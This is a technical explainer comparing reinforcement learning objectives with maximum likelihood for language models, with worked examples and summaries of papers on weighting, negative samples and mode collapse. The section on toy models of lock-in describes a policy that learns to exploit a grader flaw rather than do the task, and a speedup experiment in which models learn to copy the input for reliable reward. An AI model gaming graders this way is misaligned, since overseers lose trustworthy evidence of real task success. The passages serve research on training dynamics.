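The first term is $\nabla p$, the gradient of ordinary reinforcement learning. In this sense, reinforcement learning is a first-order approximation to maximum likelihood.

How good the approximation is depends on the prompt. Since $\nabla\, \text{pass@}k = k(1-p)^{k-1}\, \nabla p$, the $k$-th term of the series contributes $(1-p)^{k-1}\, \nabla p$. At a pass rate of 99%, the first term makes up 99% of the likelihood gradient. At a pass rate of 1%, it makes up only 1%, and it takes about 230 terms to reach 90%. Stopping after $T$ terms multiplies $\nabla p$ by

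$$w_T(p) = \frac{1 - (1-p)^T}{p}$$

which is 1 when $T = 1$ and approaches $1/p$ as $T$ grows.

### Dividing by the number of successes

The likelihood gradient has a simpler form too. We know that $\nabla p$ is the average of $r\, \nabla \log \pi_\theta$ over the model's outputs, and that $p$ is the average of $r$. Dividing one by the other leaves an average over correct outputs alone:

$$\nabla \log p = \frac{\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[r\, \nabla \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big]}{\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}[r]} = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi^+}\big[\nabla \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big]$$

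The distribution $\pi^+$ is the *success-conditioned distribution*, the model's own outputs given that they are correct. Multiplying both sides by $p$ gives the REINFORCE gradient:

$$\nabla p = p\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi^+}\big[\nabla \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big]$$

REINFORCE is therefore likelihood training on the model's own correct outputs, with each prompt weighted by its pass rate. The equivalence holds one step at a time, because $\pi^+$, the distribution of those correct outputs, changes whenever the model does.

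To estimate the two gradients, suppose we draw $N$ outputs for a prompt and $K$ of them are correct. Writing $S_i$ for the score function of output $i$, the estimates are

$$\text{REINFORCE: } \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} r_i S_i \qquad\qquad \text{MaxRL: } \frac{1}{K} \sum_{i=1}^{N} r_i S_i$$

The MaxRL estimate is zero when $K = 0$. Replacing $N$ with $K$ is the whole change, but it alters what extra samples achieve. In REINFORCE, they give a less noisy estimate of the same gradient. In MaxRL, they also bring the objective closer to likelihood. A group contains at least one success with probability pass@N, and whenever it does, the MaxRL estimate equals $\nabla \log p$ on average. Counting the groups without a success as zeros, the overall average is

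$$\text{pass@}N \cdot \nabla \log p = \frac{1 - (1-p)^N}{p}\, \nabla p$$

which is exactly the series cut off after $N$ terms.

In practice, the researchers also subtract the average score function of all the samples to reduce noise. An output's advantage is then its reward minus the group's average reward, divided by that average. If two of eight answers are correct, each correct answer gets an advantage of 3 and each wrong one gets −1, whereas GRPO would give them 1.73 and −0.58. The researchers skip prompts for which no sample succeeds, which removes one term from the series, so training with 16 samples uses 15 terms.

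### Weights for easy and hard prompts

Each objective multiplies $\nabla p$ by a different function of the pass rate:

| Objective | Weight on $\nabla p$ | $p = 0.01$ | $p = 0.5$ | $p = 0.99$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected reward | $1$ | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| GRPO | $1/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$ | 10 | 2 | 10 |
| MaxRL, 16 terms | $(1-(1-p)^{16})/p$ | 14.9 | 2 | 1 |
| Likelihood | $1/p$ | 100 | 2 | 1 |

GRPO's weight rises again as prompts become easy because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the reward. For a reward of 0 or 1 and a pass rate of $p$, this is $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, which is small when the outputs are nearly all wrong or nearly all right. At a pass rate of 99%, a correct answer gets an advantage of about 0.1, and a wrong one gets about −10.

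The GRPO row is for a very large group. With 16 samples and a pass rate of 1%, 85% of groups contain no correct answer and produce no gradient, and GRPO's average weight is about 3.7. The same holds at 99%, where most groups contain no wrong answer. In the MaxRL experiments, which use 15 terms, the weight is 14.0 at a pass rate of 1%.

Nor does a weight of 10 mean that easy prompts dominate training, because $\nabla p$ is itself small at both ends. It equals $p(1-p)$ times the difference between the average score function of the correct outputs and that of the wrong ones. If this difference has the same size for every prompt, the resulting gradients have these relative sizes:

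| Objective | $p = 0.01$ | $p = 0.5$ | $p = 0.99$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected reward | 0.01 | 0.25 | 0.01 |
| GRPO | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| Likelihood | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.01 |

Ordinary reinforcement learning gives the most weight to prompts of medium difficulty. GRPO does this less, but it still gives a prompt the model solves 1% of the time the same weight as one it solves 99% of the time. Maximizing likelihood gives the harder of these two prompts about a hundred times as much weight as the easier one.

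### Vanishing gradients

Small gradients on hard prompts had already caused trouble before RLVR became common. Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*, proved that the expected-reward gradient for a prompt is small whenever the standard deviation $\sigma$ of its reward is small:

$$\|\nabla V(x)\| \le 6\, L\, G\, \sigma^{2/3}$$

Here $V(x)$ is the expected reward, $L$ is the output length, and $G$ measures how strongly the model's logits change with its parameters. The bound holds for any reward between −1 and 1 and doesn't depend on the average reward. If a model's answers to a prompt are uniformly mediocre, that prompt produces almost no gradient.

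In a simplified linear model, reinforcement learning needs training time of at least order $1/\sigma^2$ to learn the correct label, while SFT needs only order $\log(1/\sigma)$. When successes are rare, $\sigma^2$ is roughly proportional to the pass rate. Dividing the initial pass rate by a thousand therefore makes reinforcement learning about a thousand times slower, but adds only a constant to SFT's training time.

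Reinforcement learning can struggle to learn a correct answer even when it doesn't have to sample one. Razin and colleagues tested this on classification tasks with so few labels that they could compute the exact gradient without sampling. They pretrained each network to spread its probability over several labels per example, then rewarded a label outside that set for some of the examples. Reinforcement learning could not reach a high reward on those examples in a reasonable time, while cross-entropy training did so quickly.

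In the experiments on text, three of seven datasets had many inputs with low reward and almost no reward variation. Higher learning rates didn't help, because they scale up the gradients of all the prompts together. Higher sampling temperatures and a bonus for varied outputs didn't help either, but a short round of SFT did. On NarrativeQA, a set of questions about stories, SFT with 1% of the labelled examples and 40% of the usual steps was enough for reinforcement learning to reach 96% of the reward it achieved after full SFT. This is one reason to put SFT before reinforcement learning, although the models were small by current standards.

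MaxRL addresses the same problem by changing the weights, but it can't help when every sample fails. At a pass rate of 0.01%, about one in 600 groups of 16 samples contains a success.

### MaxRL's experiments

*Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* first tests the theory on image classification, where the exact likelihood objective can be computed as ordinary cross-entropy. The researchers trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, giving a reward of 1 when the sampled class was correct. REINFORCE with a baseline made no meaningful progress from its low initial pass rate, even with very many samples per image. MaxRL came closer to cross-entropy training as the number of samples grew, and followed it closely once there were enough. A correctness signal can thus replace the label in this setting, but it requires many more samples.

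The second test used a million different mazes and a transformer with about 3 million parameters. After brief supervised training, the model had 9,000 steps of reinforcement learning with 4 to 128 samples per maze. MaxRL with 4 samples beat RLOO with 128 at every pass@k measured. RLOO is REINFORCE with the average reward of the other samples as its baseline. MaxRL with 16 samples beat GRPO with 128. By the end, the GRPO and RLOO models had almost the same pass@k as pass@1, so extra attempts at a maze hardly helped them.

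To test the methods on scarce data, the researchers trained SmolLM2-360M-Instruct for up to 50 epochs on GSM8K, which contains school arithmetic problems. RLOO and GRPO reached their best pass@1 after about 10 epochs, and their pass@k fell far below the original model's. MaxRL learned more slowly at first, but it overtook them after about 30 epochs and kept improving. Its pass@k stayed above the original model's for much of the run.

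The largest experiment trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and Qwen3-4B-Base on about 50,000 mathematics problems for 1,000 steps, with 16 samples per problem. On four tests, MaxRL matched or beat GRPO at pass@1. Its pass@k was higher than both GRPO's and the base model's in seven of the eight combinations of model and test. MaxRL needed 2.3 to 19.2 times fewer samples than GRPO to reach the same success rate when a perfect checker picked out the correct answers.

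These results support giving more weight to hard prompts, and the maze experiments show that the effect can be large. They are weaker evidence about likelihood itself, because MaxRL's weight can't exceed 15 with 16 samples. For any problem with a pass rate of 1% or less, the language models therefore trained on an objective far from likelihood. The researchers suggest that the rise in GRPO's weight on easy prompts may also contribute to its loss of pass@k, which is relevant to the wider dispute over whether reinforcement learning adds abilities.

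### Weights between and beyond the two objectives

The weight can also take forms other than 1 or $1/p$. Zheng (2026), in *RL2ML*, defines a family of objectives with the weight $p^{-\gamma}$. Setting $\gamma = 0$ gives ordinary reinforcement learning, $\gamma = 1$ gives likelihood, and larger values give hard prompts even more weight. GRPO behaves like $\gamma = 0.5$ when the pass rate is low.

For each $\gamma$, Zheng derives an estimator that is exact on average for a finite version of the objective. It multiplies the average score function of the correct samples by a factor that depends on the number of correct samples. If only one of 16 samples is correct, this factor is 1/16 for $\gamma = 0$, about 0.28 for $\gamma = 0.5$, 1 for $\gamma = 1$ and 8.5 for $\gamma = 2$. Setting $\gamma$ above 1 thus amplifies the groups with the noisiest estimates, since the score function of a single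 correct sample can differ greatly from the average over all possible correct samples.

Zheng's paper is theoretical and mainly argues that likelihood isn't always the best choice. It compares how much steps of equal length improve a chosen test metric, so that larger weights don't look better just because they move the model further. If prompts don't interfere with one another, the best weights for a single small step are proportional to how much the metric rises with each prompt's pass rate. Pass@1 rises equally with every prompt's pass rate, so plain REINFORCE is best for that metric. Likelihood weights are best when the metric is the average log pass rate.

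MaxRL's gains in pass@1 seem to conflict with this, but they came after hundreds or thousands of steps. A plausible explanation is that emphasizing hard prompts early in training helps later, once the model solves them often enough to learn from them efficiently. Arguments about a single step don't account for this delayed benefit.

Tang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Verifiable Rewards*, approach the likelihood objective without checking sampled answers at all. Their method, JEPO, has the model write a chain of thought $c$ and then computes the probability of a known reference answer $a^*$ given that chain. The objective is a lower bound on the log-probability of the answer:

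$$\log \pi_\theta(a^* \mid x) \ge \mathbb{E}_{c \sim \pi_\theta}\big[\log \pi_\theta(a^* \mid x, c)\big]$$

The gradient of the expected log-probability of an answer, given a chain of thought sampled from the model, is the sum of a reward-weighted term and a likelihood term. The first is REINFORCE on the chain of thought, with the log-probability of the answer as the reward. The second is ordinary SFT on the answer, given the chain.

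The bound can be loose. If one chain gives the answer a probability of 0.9 and another gives it 0.001, the average log-probability is −3.5, while the logarithm of the average probability is −0.8. Tang and colleagues therefore average the answer's probability over several chains before taking the logarithm, which tightens the bound and generally improved results. On mathematics with checkable answers, JEPO did as well as RLVR. JEPO also works on written proofs, which a simple program can't check, and it gave the reference proofs a higher likelihood than SFT did.

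### Rewards with more than two values

The pass rate is undefined when rewards vary continuously. Ramasubramanian, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning*, solve this by treating every reward threshold $\tau$ as a separate pass mark. Let $p(\tau)$ be the probability that an output's reward exceeds $\tau$. For rewards between 0 and 1, expected reward and their method, TailRL, maximise

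$$\text{Expected reward: } \int_0^1 p(\tau)\, d\tau \qquad\qquad \text{TailRL: } \int_0^1 \log p(\tau)\, d\tau$$

TailRL's gradient is a sum over $k$ of the gradient of the expected best reward among $k$ samples, weighted by $1/k$. MaxRL's gradient uses the same weights, but with pass@k instead of the expected best reward. When rewards are only 0 or 1, all of TailRL's thresholds coincide and it becomes MaxRL.

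The method computes the weights by splitting one unit of credit at each threshold equally among the samples that exceed it. Suppose four outputs earn 0.2, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.9. All four share the credit up to 0.2, the top three share it from 0.2 to 0.4, and the best output gets all of it above 0.4. The weights are 0.05, 0.12, 0.12 and 0.62. The best output's weight is about 12 times the worst's, compared with 4.5 times in plain REINFORCE. Training then subtracts the average weight, as with an ordinary baseline.

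In a maze experiment, researchers varied the amount of supervised training so that the initial model's rate of finding a shortest path ranged from 1% down to 0.01%. TailRL, GRPO and RLOO performed similarly when starting from the higher success rates, but only TailRL learned reliably from the lowest. Partial rewards for getting closer to the goal made this possible, because with a 0-or-1 reward almost every group would have contained only failures.

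In one experiment, Qwen3-1.7B rewrote slow C++ programs to make them faster. Its reward was the speedup, or zero if the new program failed a test, so copying the input unchanged reliably earned a reward of 1. Initially, 74.4% of its rewrites were incorrect, 23.5% were correct but no faster, and only 2.1% were correct and faster. With GRPO and RLOO, the model soon learned to copy the input, with over 98% of outputs correct and an average reward just below 1. With TailRL, it made more errors but reached an average reward of 2.92. On held-out programs, the best of 1,024 rewrites from the TailRL model was 7.7 times faster on average, while the best from the other two methods was no faster than the input.

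TailRL achieved higher average reward here than the other methods, even though average reward is what they maximise. The gradient of expected reward first led the model towards copying, although the objective did not favour copying in the long run. A model that only copies no longer generates any better outputs to learn from.

TailRL and RLOO had similar pass@1 on a task that required clicking the right place in a screenshot. But TailRL matched RLOO's 1,024-sample success rate with 8 samples on a 3-billion-parameter model and 4 samples on a 7-billion-parameter model.

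### How failures get negative weights

The likelihood gradients above average only over successes. Subtracting a baseline from the reward gives failures a weight too. If the baseline is the pass rate $p$, a correct output has weight $1 - p$ and a wrong one has weight $-p$. At a pass rate of 1%, each success has a weight of 0.99 and each failure a weight of −0.01, but failures are 99 times as common, so the weights average to zero.

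*Filtered fine-tuning* has no negative weights. Developers sample several answers to each prompt, discard the wrong ones, and run ordinary SFT on the rest. Rejection sampling and STaR, a 2022 method that repeats the cycle, both work this way. The rule for keeping answers determines how much each prompt counts. If developers keep every correct answer, prompts count in proportion to their pass rates, and the first gradient step is REINFORCE without a baseline. If they keep one correct answer for each prompt that has any, the first step is on average exactly MaxRL with $N$ terms. Later steps differ from both methods because the samples no longer come from the current model.

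It is tempting to think that negative weights teach the model something that positive ones can't. For the average gradient on fresh samples, this is wrong. Score functions average to zero over all the model's outputs, so

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[r\, \nabla \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big] = -\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[(1-r)\, \nabla \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big]$$

The left side uses only correct outputs and raises their probability, while the right side uses only wrong outputs and lowers theirs. The two sides are equal because the probability of being right and the probability of being wrong sum to one.

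Individual steps are very different, however. Take the earlier example in which a model gives probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 to answers A, B and C, and only B is correct:

| Sampled answer | How often | Weight | Step on the logits of A, B, C | Probability of B afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B (correct) | 0.2 | +1 | −0.7, +0.8, −0.1 | 0.50 |
| A (wrong) | 0.7 | −1 | −0.3, +0.2, +0.1 | 0.28 |
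| C (wrong) | 0.1 | −1 | +0.7, +0.2, −0.9 | 0.14 |

The positive step averages to (−0.14, 0.16, −0.02) when weighted by how often each answer comes up, and so do the two negative steps together. But penalising C alone makes the correct answer *less* likely, because most of the freed probability goes to A.

Which of the two estimates is noisier therefore depends on the pass rate. If all score functions are about equally large, training only on failures is about ten times as noisy as training only on successes when the pass rate is 1%, and about a tenth as noisy when it is 99%. Using the pass rate as a baseline gives the larger weight to the rarer, more informative kind of output.

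### Training on only successes or only failures

Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 7,500 mathematics problems with eight samples each. One run used only the correct samples, with a weight of +1, and another used only the wrong ones, with a weight of −1. They tested the results on MATH, a set of competition problems, and on the AIME 2025 competition:

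| Training | MATH pass@1 | MATH pass@256 | AIME pass@1 | AIME pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 63.2% | 96.9% | 6.1% | 46.7% |
| GRPO | 76.3% | 95.5% | 10.3% | 50.0% |
| Only successes | 74.1% | 91.2% | 11.6% | 43.3% |
| Only failures | 75.7% | 96.9% | 10.0% | 53.3% |

Training on failures alone nearly matched GRPO at pass@1 and kept the base model's pass@256 on MATH. Training on successes alone lowered pass@256 by almost six points. The AIME results show the same pattern but are weak evidence, since the competition has only 30 problems and the base model and the failures-only model differ by two. With Qwen3-4B, training on failures raised MATH pass@1 to 94.0%, while training on successes did not improve it.

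The researchers explain this by how updates change the probabilities of single tokens. Raising the probability of a token from a correct answer also lowers the probabilities of equally good alternatives, as in pretraining. Lowering the probability of a token from a wrong answer raises those of the alternatives in proportion to their current values, which preserves more of the model's existing knowledge.

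This describes individual steps accurately, but it can't be the whole explanation, because both kinds of step have the same average on fresh samples. Sampling noise probably explains much of the rest. On a problem that the model always solves, the true gradient is zero, yet training on successes without a baseline still raises the probability of every sampled answer. An answer that happens to be sampled more often becomes more probable, so it is sampled even more often and gradually displaces the others. Training on failures makes no updates on such a problem, because there are no failures to train on. Reusing each batch for several updates and averaging the loss over tokens may add further differences.

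If noise is the explanation, the advantage should reverse on problems the model rarely solves. *Mirage or Method* (2025) reports such a reversal. On mathematics, where Qwen2.5-7B was already strong, training on only successes or only failures gave about 95% of the improvement from full reinforcement learning. On tasks where the models were weak, training on successes worked better, and it raised Qwen2.5-7B's score on the SynLogic logic puzzles to 24.8. When almost every answer is wrong, penalising one mostly moves probability to other wrong answers.

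*How much do LLMs learn from negative examples?* (2025) found that models learn far more from plausible wrong answers than from obviously wrong ones. During one critical phase of training, an additional negative example improved accuracy ten times as much as an additional positive one. *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal* (2026) builds on this by training a separate model to write wrong answers with convincing reasoning, to use as negative samples. In the three-answer example, penalising the likely error helped the correct answer and penalising the unlikely one hurt it, which suggests why this could work.

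### Why negative weights can be unstable

The step on a sampled token's logit is proportional to one minus the token's probability. Raising the probability is self-limiting, because the step shrinks toward zero as the token becomes certain, and the log-probability can never exceed zero. Lowering the probability makes the step larger, and the log-probability can fall without limit.

Fresh sampling limits this because the model soon stops producing the outputs that training penalises. The protection is weaker when developers reuse old samples, and it disappears when they train on a fixed set of bad answers. PPO's clipping helps by limiting how far each batch can lower a token's probability.

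A negative weight on a whole answer also penalises the good steps in it, and a wrong answer can contain many of them. For *Unearthing Gems from Stones* (2025), researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B-Base with positive weight on 19,000 long reasoning traces that all ended in a wrong answer. Many of these traces included useful habits, such as checking a result or trying another approach. The fine-tuned model beat the standard instruction-tuned version by 31.67% on the AIME 2024 competition, and trailed a model trained on correct traces for the same prompts by 5–10% across tests.

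Zhu and colleagues saw performance decline noticeably when they trained on only incorrect answers for hundreds of steps. Including correct answers at a tenth of their usual weight prevented the decline with little loss of coverage, and the model scored 76.6% at pass@1 and 96.7% at pass@256 on MATH.

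## The distributions the two objectives aim at

The weights on individual outputs determine the next step of training, but where a long run ends up depends on the objective's optimum, the distribution over outputs that no further change could improve. For likelihood training, the optimum is the distribution of the data. For reward training, it depends on the reward and on whether developers penalise the model for moving away from the reference model.

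### The target of likelihood training

If $q$ is the distribution of the data, the forward KL divergence between it and the model splits into two parts:

$$\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, \pi_\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim q}\big[\log q(y)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{y \sim q}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y)\big]$$

The first term of the divergence doesn't depend on the model, and the second, including its minus sign, is the cross-entropy loss. Lowering the loss therefore lowers the divergence by the same amount, and both are lowest when the model matches the data exactly. If half the answers to a question in the corpus are A and half are B, the model with the lowest loss produces each half the time, whether or not A is true.

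The blog post *Pre-training and RL as minimizing KL* (2025) gives a practical reason for using forward KL. A corpus provides samples of the data but not the probability of each sample. Among f-divergences, a broad class of measures, forward KL is the only one whose gradient developers can estimate from such samples alone.

Strictly, the pretraining target is the distribution of the finite training corpus, and a model that matched it perfectly could only reproduce documents from that corpus. Pretraining normally stops far short of a perfect match, so it is more useful to treat the target as the wider distribution of text that the corpus came from.

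### Reward without a penalty

Expected reward is highest when all the probability is on the outputs with the highest reward, however the model divides it among them. In the example with answers A, B and C, suppose that A and B are both correct. A model then has an expected reward of 1 whether it always answers A, always answers B or alternates between them. If a grader instead gives A a reward of 1 and B 0.99, always answering A becomes the only optimum.

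Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, call this *distribution collapse*. They stress that it would happen even if training sampled every possible output equally often and the reward captured human preferences perfectly, because the optimum would still contain only the highest-scoring outputs. They list reports of repetitive or less fluent text after reward training in translation, summarisation, dialogue and code generation. They also point out that a full distribution is useful even for tasks where the user needs only a single best output, because it shows how uncertain the model is.

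### The optimum with a KL penalty

The usual remedy is the KL penalty. With a coefficient $\beta$ for its strength, the objective for one prompt is

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

To find its optimum, we write the reward as $\beta \log e^{r/\beta}$ and collect everything inside one logarithm:

$$
\begin{aligned}
J(\pi) &= -\beta\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}}\right] \\
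&= -\beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*) + \beta \log Z
\end{aligned}
$$

where

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}, \qquad Z = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

The constant $Z$ makes the probabilities sum to one. Since $\beta \log Z$ doesn't depend on the model and a KL divergence is never negative, the best possible model is $\pi^*$. This is the *reward-tilted* distribution, obtained by multiplying each of the reference model's probabilities by $e^{r/\beta}$ and renormalising.

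In the example, the reference probabilities are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the rewards are 1, 1 and 0. At $\beta = 1$, the first two probabilities get a factor of $e \approx 2.72$ and the third a factor of 1. The products are 1.903, 0.544 and 0.1, and dividing by their sum gives the third row of this table:

| | A (correct) | B (correct) | C (wrong) | Ratio of A to B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.700 | 0.200 | 0.100 | 3.5 |
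| Optimum at β = 10 | 0.707 | 0.202 | 0.091 | 3.5 |
| Optimum at β = 1 | 0.747 | 0.214 | 0.039 | 3.5 |
| Optimum at β = 0.1 | 0.778 | 0.222 | 0.000005 | 3.5 |

A weaker penalty lowers the wrong answer's probability further, but A and B keep their ratio of 3.5 to 1 at every positive $\beta$ because both are multiplied by the same factor. Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2026) prove in *Whatever Remains Must Be True* that the optimum approaches the success-conditioned distribution $\pi^+$ as $\beta$ approaches zero. At zero, every mixture of A and B is optimal again. A very small penalty thus selects the optimum that has the reference model's proportions of A and B.

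Penalised reward training minimises a reverse KL divergence, while pretraining minimises a forward one. *Pre-training and RL as minimizing KL* attributes this difference to the information available to each method. Pretraining has samples from its target but not their probabilities. Reinforcement learning can compute the target probability of any output, up to the constant $Z$, but has no samples from the target. The target doesn't determine the direction, however, because fine-tuning on the reference model's own correct answers is likelihood training on samples from $\pi^+$, and so uses forward KL to approach nearly the same target as reward training.

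As RLHF Book's *Lecture 10*, which accompanies Lambert's textbook, notes, the equivalence doesn't cover RLVR runs without the penalty.

### The pretrained model as a prior

Korbak and colleagues read the formula for $\pi^*$ as Bayes' rule. The reference model is the prior, $e^{r/\beta}$ is the evidence, and the optimum is the posterior. In the example, the odds of a correct answer are 9 to 1 before training. At $\beta = 1$ the reward multiplies them by 2.72, which gives about 24.5 to 1, and at $\beta = 0.1$ it multiplies them by about 22,000. A smaller $\beta$ therefore makes the same reward stronger evidence.

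On this reading, the penalty is part of the definition of what the model should become. This reading also separates the choice of a target from the method of reaching it. Suppose developers want a chatbot that never swears but is otherwise unchanged. The natural target is the reference model with all outputs that contain swearing removed and the rest kept in their old proportions. Developers can train a model to approximate that target, or leave the reference model unchanged and discard samples that contain swearing when people use it.

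Korbak and colleagues also argue that reinforcement learning is a poor framework for fine-tuning language models. They write that maximising reward without a KL term leads to degenerate text, whereas Generative Distributional Control, which minimises a forward KL divergence to a chosen target and isn't equivalent to reinforcement learning, gets results comparable with penalised reward training. They conclude that the divergence explains the good results. Their point about Generative Distributional Control still holds, but RLVR has weakened their point about unpenalised training, because developers now often omit the penalty and get useful models. One likely reason is that degenerate text rarely passes a correctness check, though it can score well under a learned reward model. Another is that training runs stop long before the optimum.

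Korbak's later thesis, *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024), extends the Bayesian view to pretraining. Developers can score each document in a corpus by how well it fits human preferences, then train the model by ordinary maximum likelihood to imitate text conditional on its score. Korbak found that using human feedback this way from the start tended to work better than using it only in supervised fine-tuning. Likelihood training can therefore aim at something other than the raw data distribution.

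### What one step does to two correct answers

The penalised optimum preserves the ratio of A to B, but a plain policy-gradient step doesn't. At the start, the expected reward is 0.9, so A and B each have an advantage of 0.1 and C has one of −0.9. The average step on each answer's logit is its advantage times its probability, because the model samples likely answers more often. Likelihood training on data split evenly between A and B changes each logit by the answer's share of the data minus its current probability. The table shows one step of size 1 for each:

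| Training | Step on the logits of A, B, C | Probabilities afterwards | Ratio of A to B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 0.700, 0.200, 0.100 | 3.5 |
| Expected reward | +0.07, +0.02, −0.09 | 0.718, 0.195, 0.087 | 3.7 |
| Likelihood, data split evenly | −0.2, +0.3, −0.1 | 0.614, 0.289, 0.097 | 2.1 |

The reward step widens the ratio, and the likelihood step narrows it. Although B is correct and its logit rises under reward training, its probability falls slightly because A's logit rises more.

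Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, give the general formula. When training follows the exact gradient of expected reward in very small steps, any two outputs $i$ and $j$ with advantages $a_i$ and $a_j$ satisfy

$$\frac{d}{dt} \log \frac{\pi_i}{\pi_j} = \pi_i a_i - \pi_j a_j$$

If two outputs are equally good, the more probable one becomes even more probable relative to the other. Solving the equations for the example gives a ratio of A to B of about 9 to 1 when C has fallen to 1%, and about 26 to 1 when C has fallen to 0.1%.

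Expected reward does not make collapse inevitable, though Sinha and colleagues conclude that it does, whatever the optimiser or regularisation. The advantages of A and B both equal C's remaining probability, so the drift slows as C disappears. If every output earned the same reward, the probabilities would not change at all. A KL penalty also changes the optimum to one where B keeps its share.

The optimiser matters as well. The *natural* policy gradient rescales each step according to how much it changes the output distribution, and this removes the factor of probability. Each logit then changes by the advantage alone, which is (0.1, 0.1, −0.9) in the example and leaves the ratio at 3.5. *Reward-rate Policy Gradient for Efficient Machine Learning Engineering Agents* (2026) derives what happens over many such steps from a uniform start. With a fixed reward and a start at the reference model,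 the same algebra gives

$$\pi_k(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{\eta k\, r(y)}$$

after $k$ steps of size $\eta$. This is the penalised optimum for $\beta = 1/(\eta k)$, even though the run has no penalty. Stopping early then does the same job as a penalty. Developers don't train large language models with exact natural gradients, and in a real network different outputs share parameters, so neither calculation carries over directly. But the drift towards A clearly comes from the update rule as well as the objective.

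As a remedy, Sinha and colleagues propose dividing each reward by the probability of its outcome. In the example, the step becomes (−0.4, 0.6, −0.2), twice the likelihood step in the table. The result is likelihood training on a distribution proportional to the reward. On a two-dimensional grid with several equally good end points, the error relative to that distribution fell from 0.028 with GRPO to 0.003 with their method, but the gain was much smaller in four dimensions. The method estimates an outcome's probability from how often it occurs in a group of samples, so it has no effect when every sample has a different outcome. It suits tasks where many texts lead to the same final answer.

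*Mode collapse in RL may be fueled by the update equation* also attributes mode collapse to the update. It proposes an alternative that gives an action only a finite amount of reinforcement, so training stops reinforcing the action once the model's estimate of its value is accurate.

### Toy models of lock-in

The same arithmetic applies to toy models from Geodesic, a group that studies how a model's state before reinforcement learning shapes the result. In a blog post, Young and a colleague consider a policy with three actions, two of which earn the same high reward. They prove that the exact gradient produces what they call "rich-get-richer" dynamics. If one of the two high-reward actions starts out more likely, its probability relative to the other keeps rising as long as the policy still produces the worse action.

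Sampling makes the result less predictable. When all actions start with equal probability, the exact gradient is the same for the two good actions, but simulated runs with sampled actions end at quite different distributions because an early lead gained by chance reinforces itself. Small batches and high learning rates strengthen this effect.

In a second model, the rewards differ. The policy can attempt a task honestly, which works 80% of the time, or exploit a flaw in the grader, which always works. It starts with a 20% chance of attempting the task honestly, 2% of using the exploit, and 78% of doing neither. The honest attempt's logit initially rises more than seven times as fast as the exploit's, despite its lower reward. Once honest attempts are common, however, their advantage is close to zero while the exploit's is still about 0.2, so the policy eventually moves to the exploit. The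 initial distribution determines which behaviour the policy learns first, but it only delays reaching the optimum.

When rewards are equal there is no such correction, which matters for anything the reward doesn't measure. In a third model, two motives lead to the same actions in training but different actions elsewhere. Whichever motive is more common at the start comes to dominate, and the training curves look identical either way.

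Young and a colleague present these models as sources of intuition and say they don't prove anything about language models. The results also depend on how the policy turns parameters into probabilities, as the natural gradient illustrates. Some evidence from real runs agrees with the toy models. Nguyen, La and colleagues (2025), in *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox*, found that RLVR on mathematics mainly reinforced answers that were already likely under the base model, whether or not they were correct. They also found that learning to solve some problems made correct solutions to others less likely. The toy models leave out this second effect because they have only one task.

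### Whether the penalised target is itself too narrow

If lock-in were the whole explanation for lost variety, better optimisation would solve the problem. GX-Chen and colleagues argue that it wouldn't, because the target itself is often narrow. Their argument uses the ratio between two outputs at the penalised optimum, from which the constant $Z$ cancels:

$$\log \frac{\pi^*(y_1)}{\pi^*(y_2)} = \log \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2)} + \frac{r(y_1) - r(y_2)}{\beta}$$

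A weak penalty greatly amplifies differences in reward. At $\beta = 0.001$, a value that the paper describes as common, a reward gap of 0.1 multiplies the ratio by about $10^{43}$. But when rewards are equal, the second term is zero and the ratio stays as it was in the reference model, however weak the penalty. For example, if an unusual proof earns the same reward as the standard one but is a million times rarer before training, it is still a million times rarer at the optimum.

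The formula also predicts the value of $\beta$ at which the optimum switches from one output to another. In a small simulation, one region had a reward of 0.75 and another a reward of 1, but the first was about 6.7 times as likely under the reference model. The formula puts the switch at $\beta \approx 0.13$, and the preference changed between 0.15 and 0.10. Penalising forward KL instead gives a different family of optima but doesn't make the rarer answer more likely relative to the more common one. At $\beta = 1$, the optimum in the three-answer example would be about (0.738, 0.211, 0.051), with A and B still at 3.5 to 1.

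To test the argument on a language model, GX-Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B to output either 1 or 2, with the same reward of 1 for both answers. Across several values of $\beta$ and random seeds, all but one of the ordinary runs ended up producing only one of the two numbers. In most of them it was 1, which was already more likely under the base model.

The theory of the optimum doesn't predict this result. At the optimum, the two numbers would keep their original ratio, and no run would settle on the less likely one. Drift and sampling noise, as in the toy models, explain both outcomes better. The experiment shows convincingly that a KL penalty of ordinary strength doesn't preserve variety, but it doesn't show that the target causes the loss.

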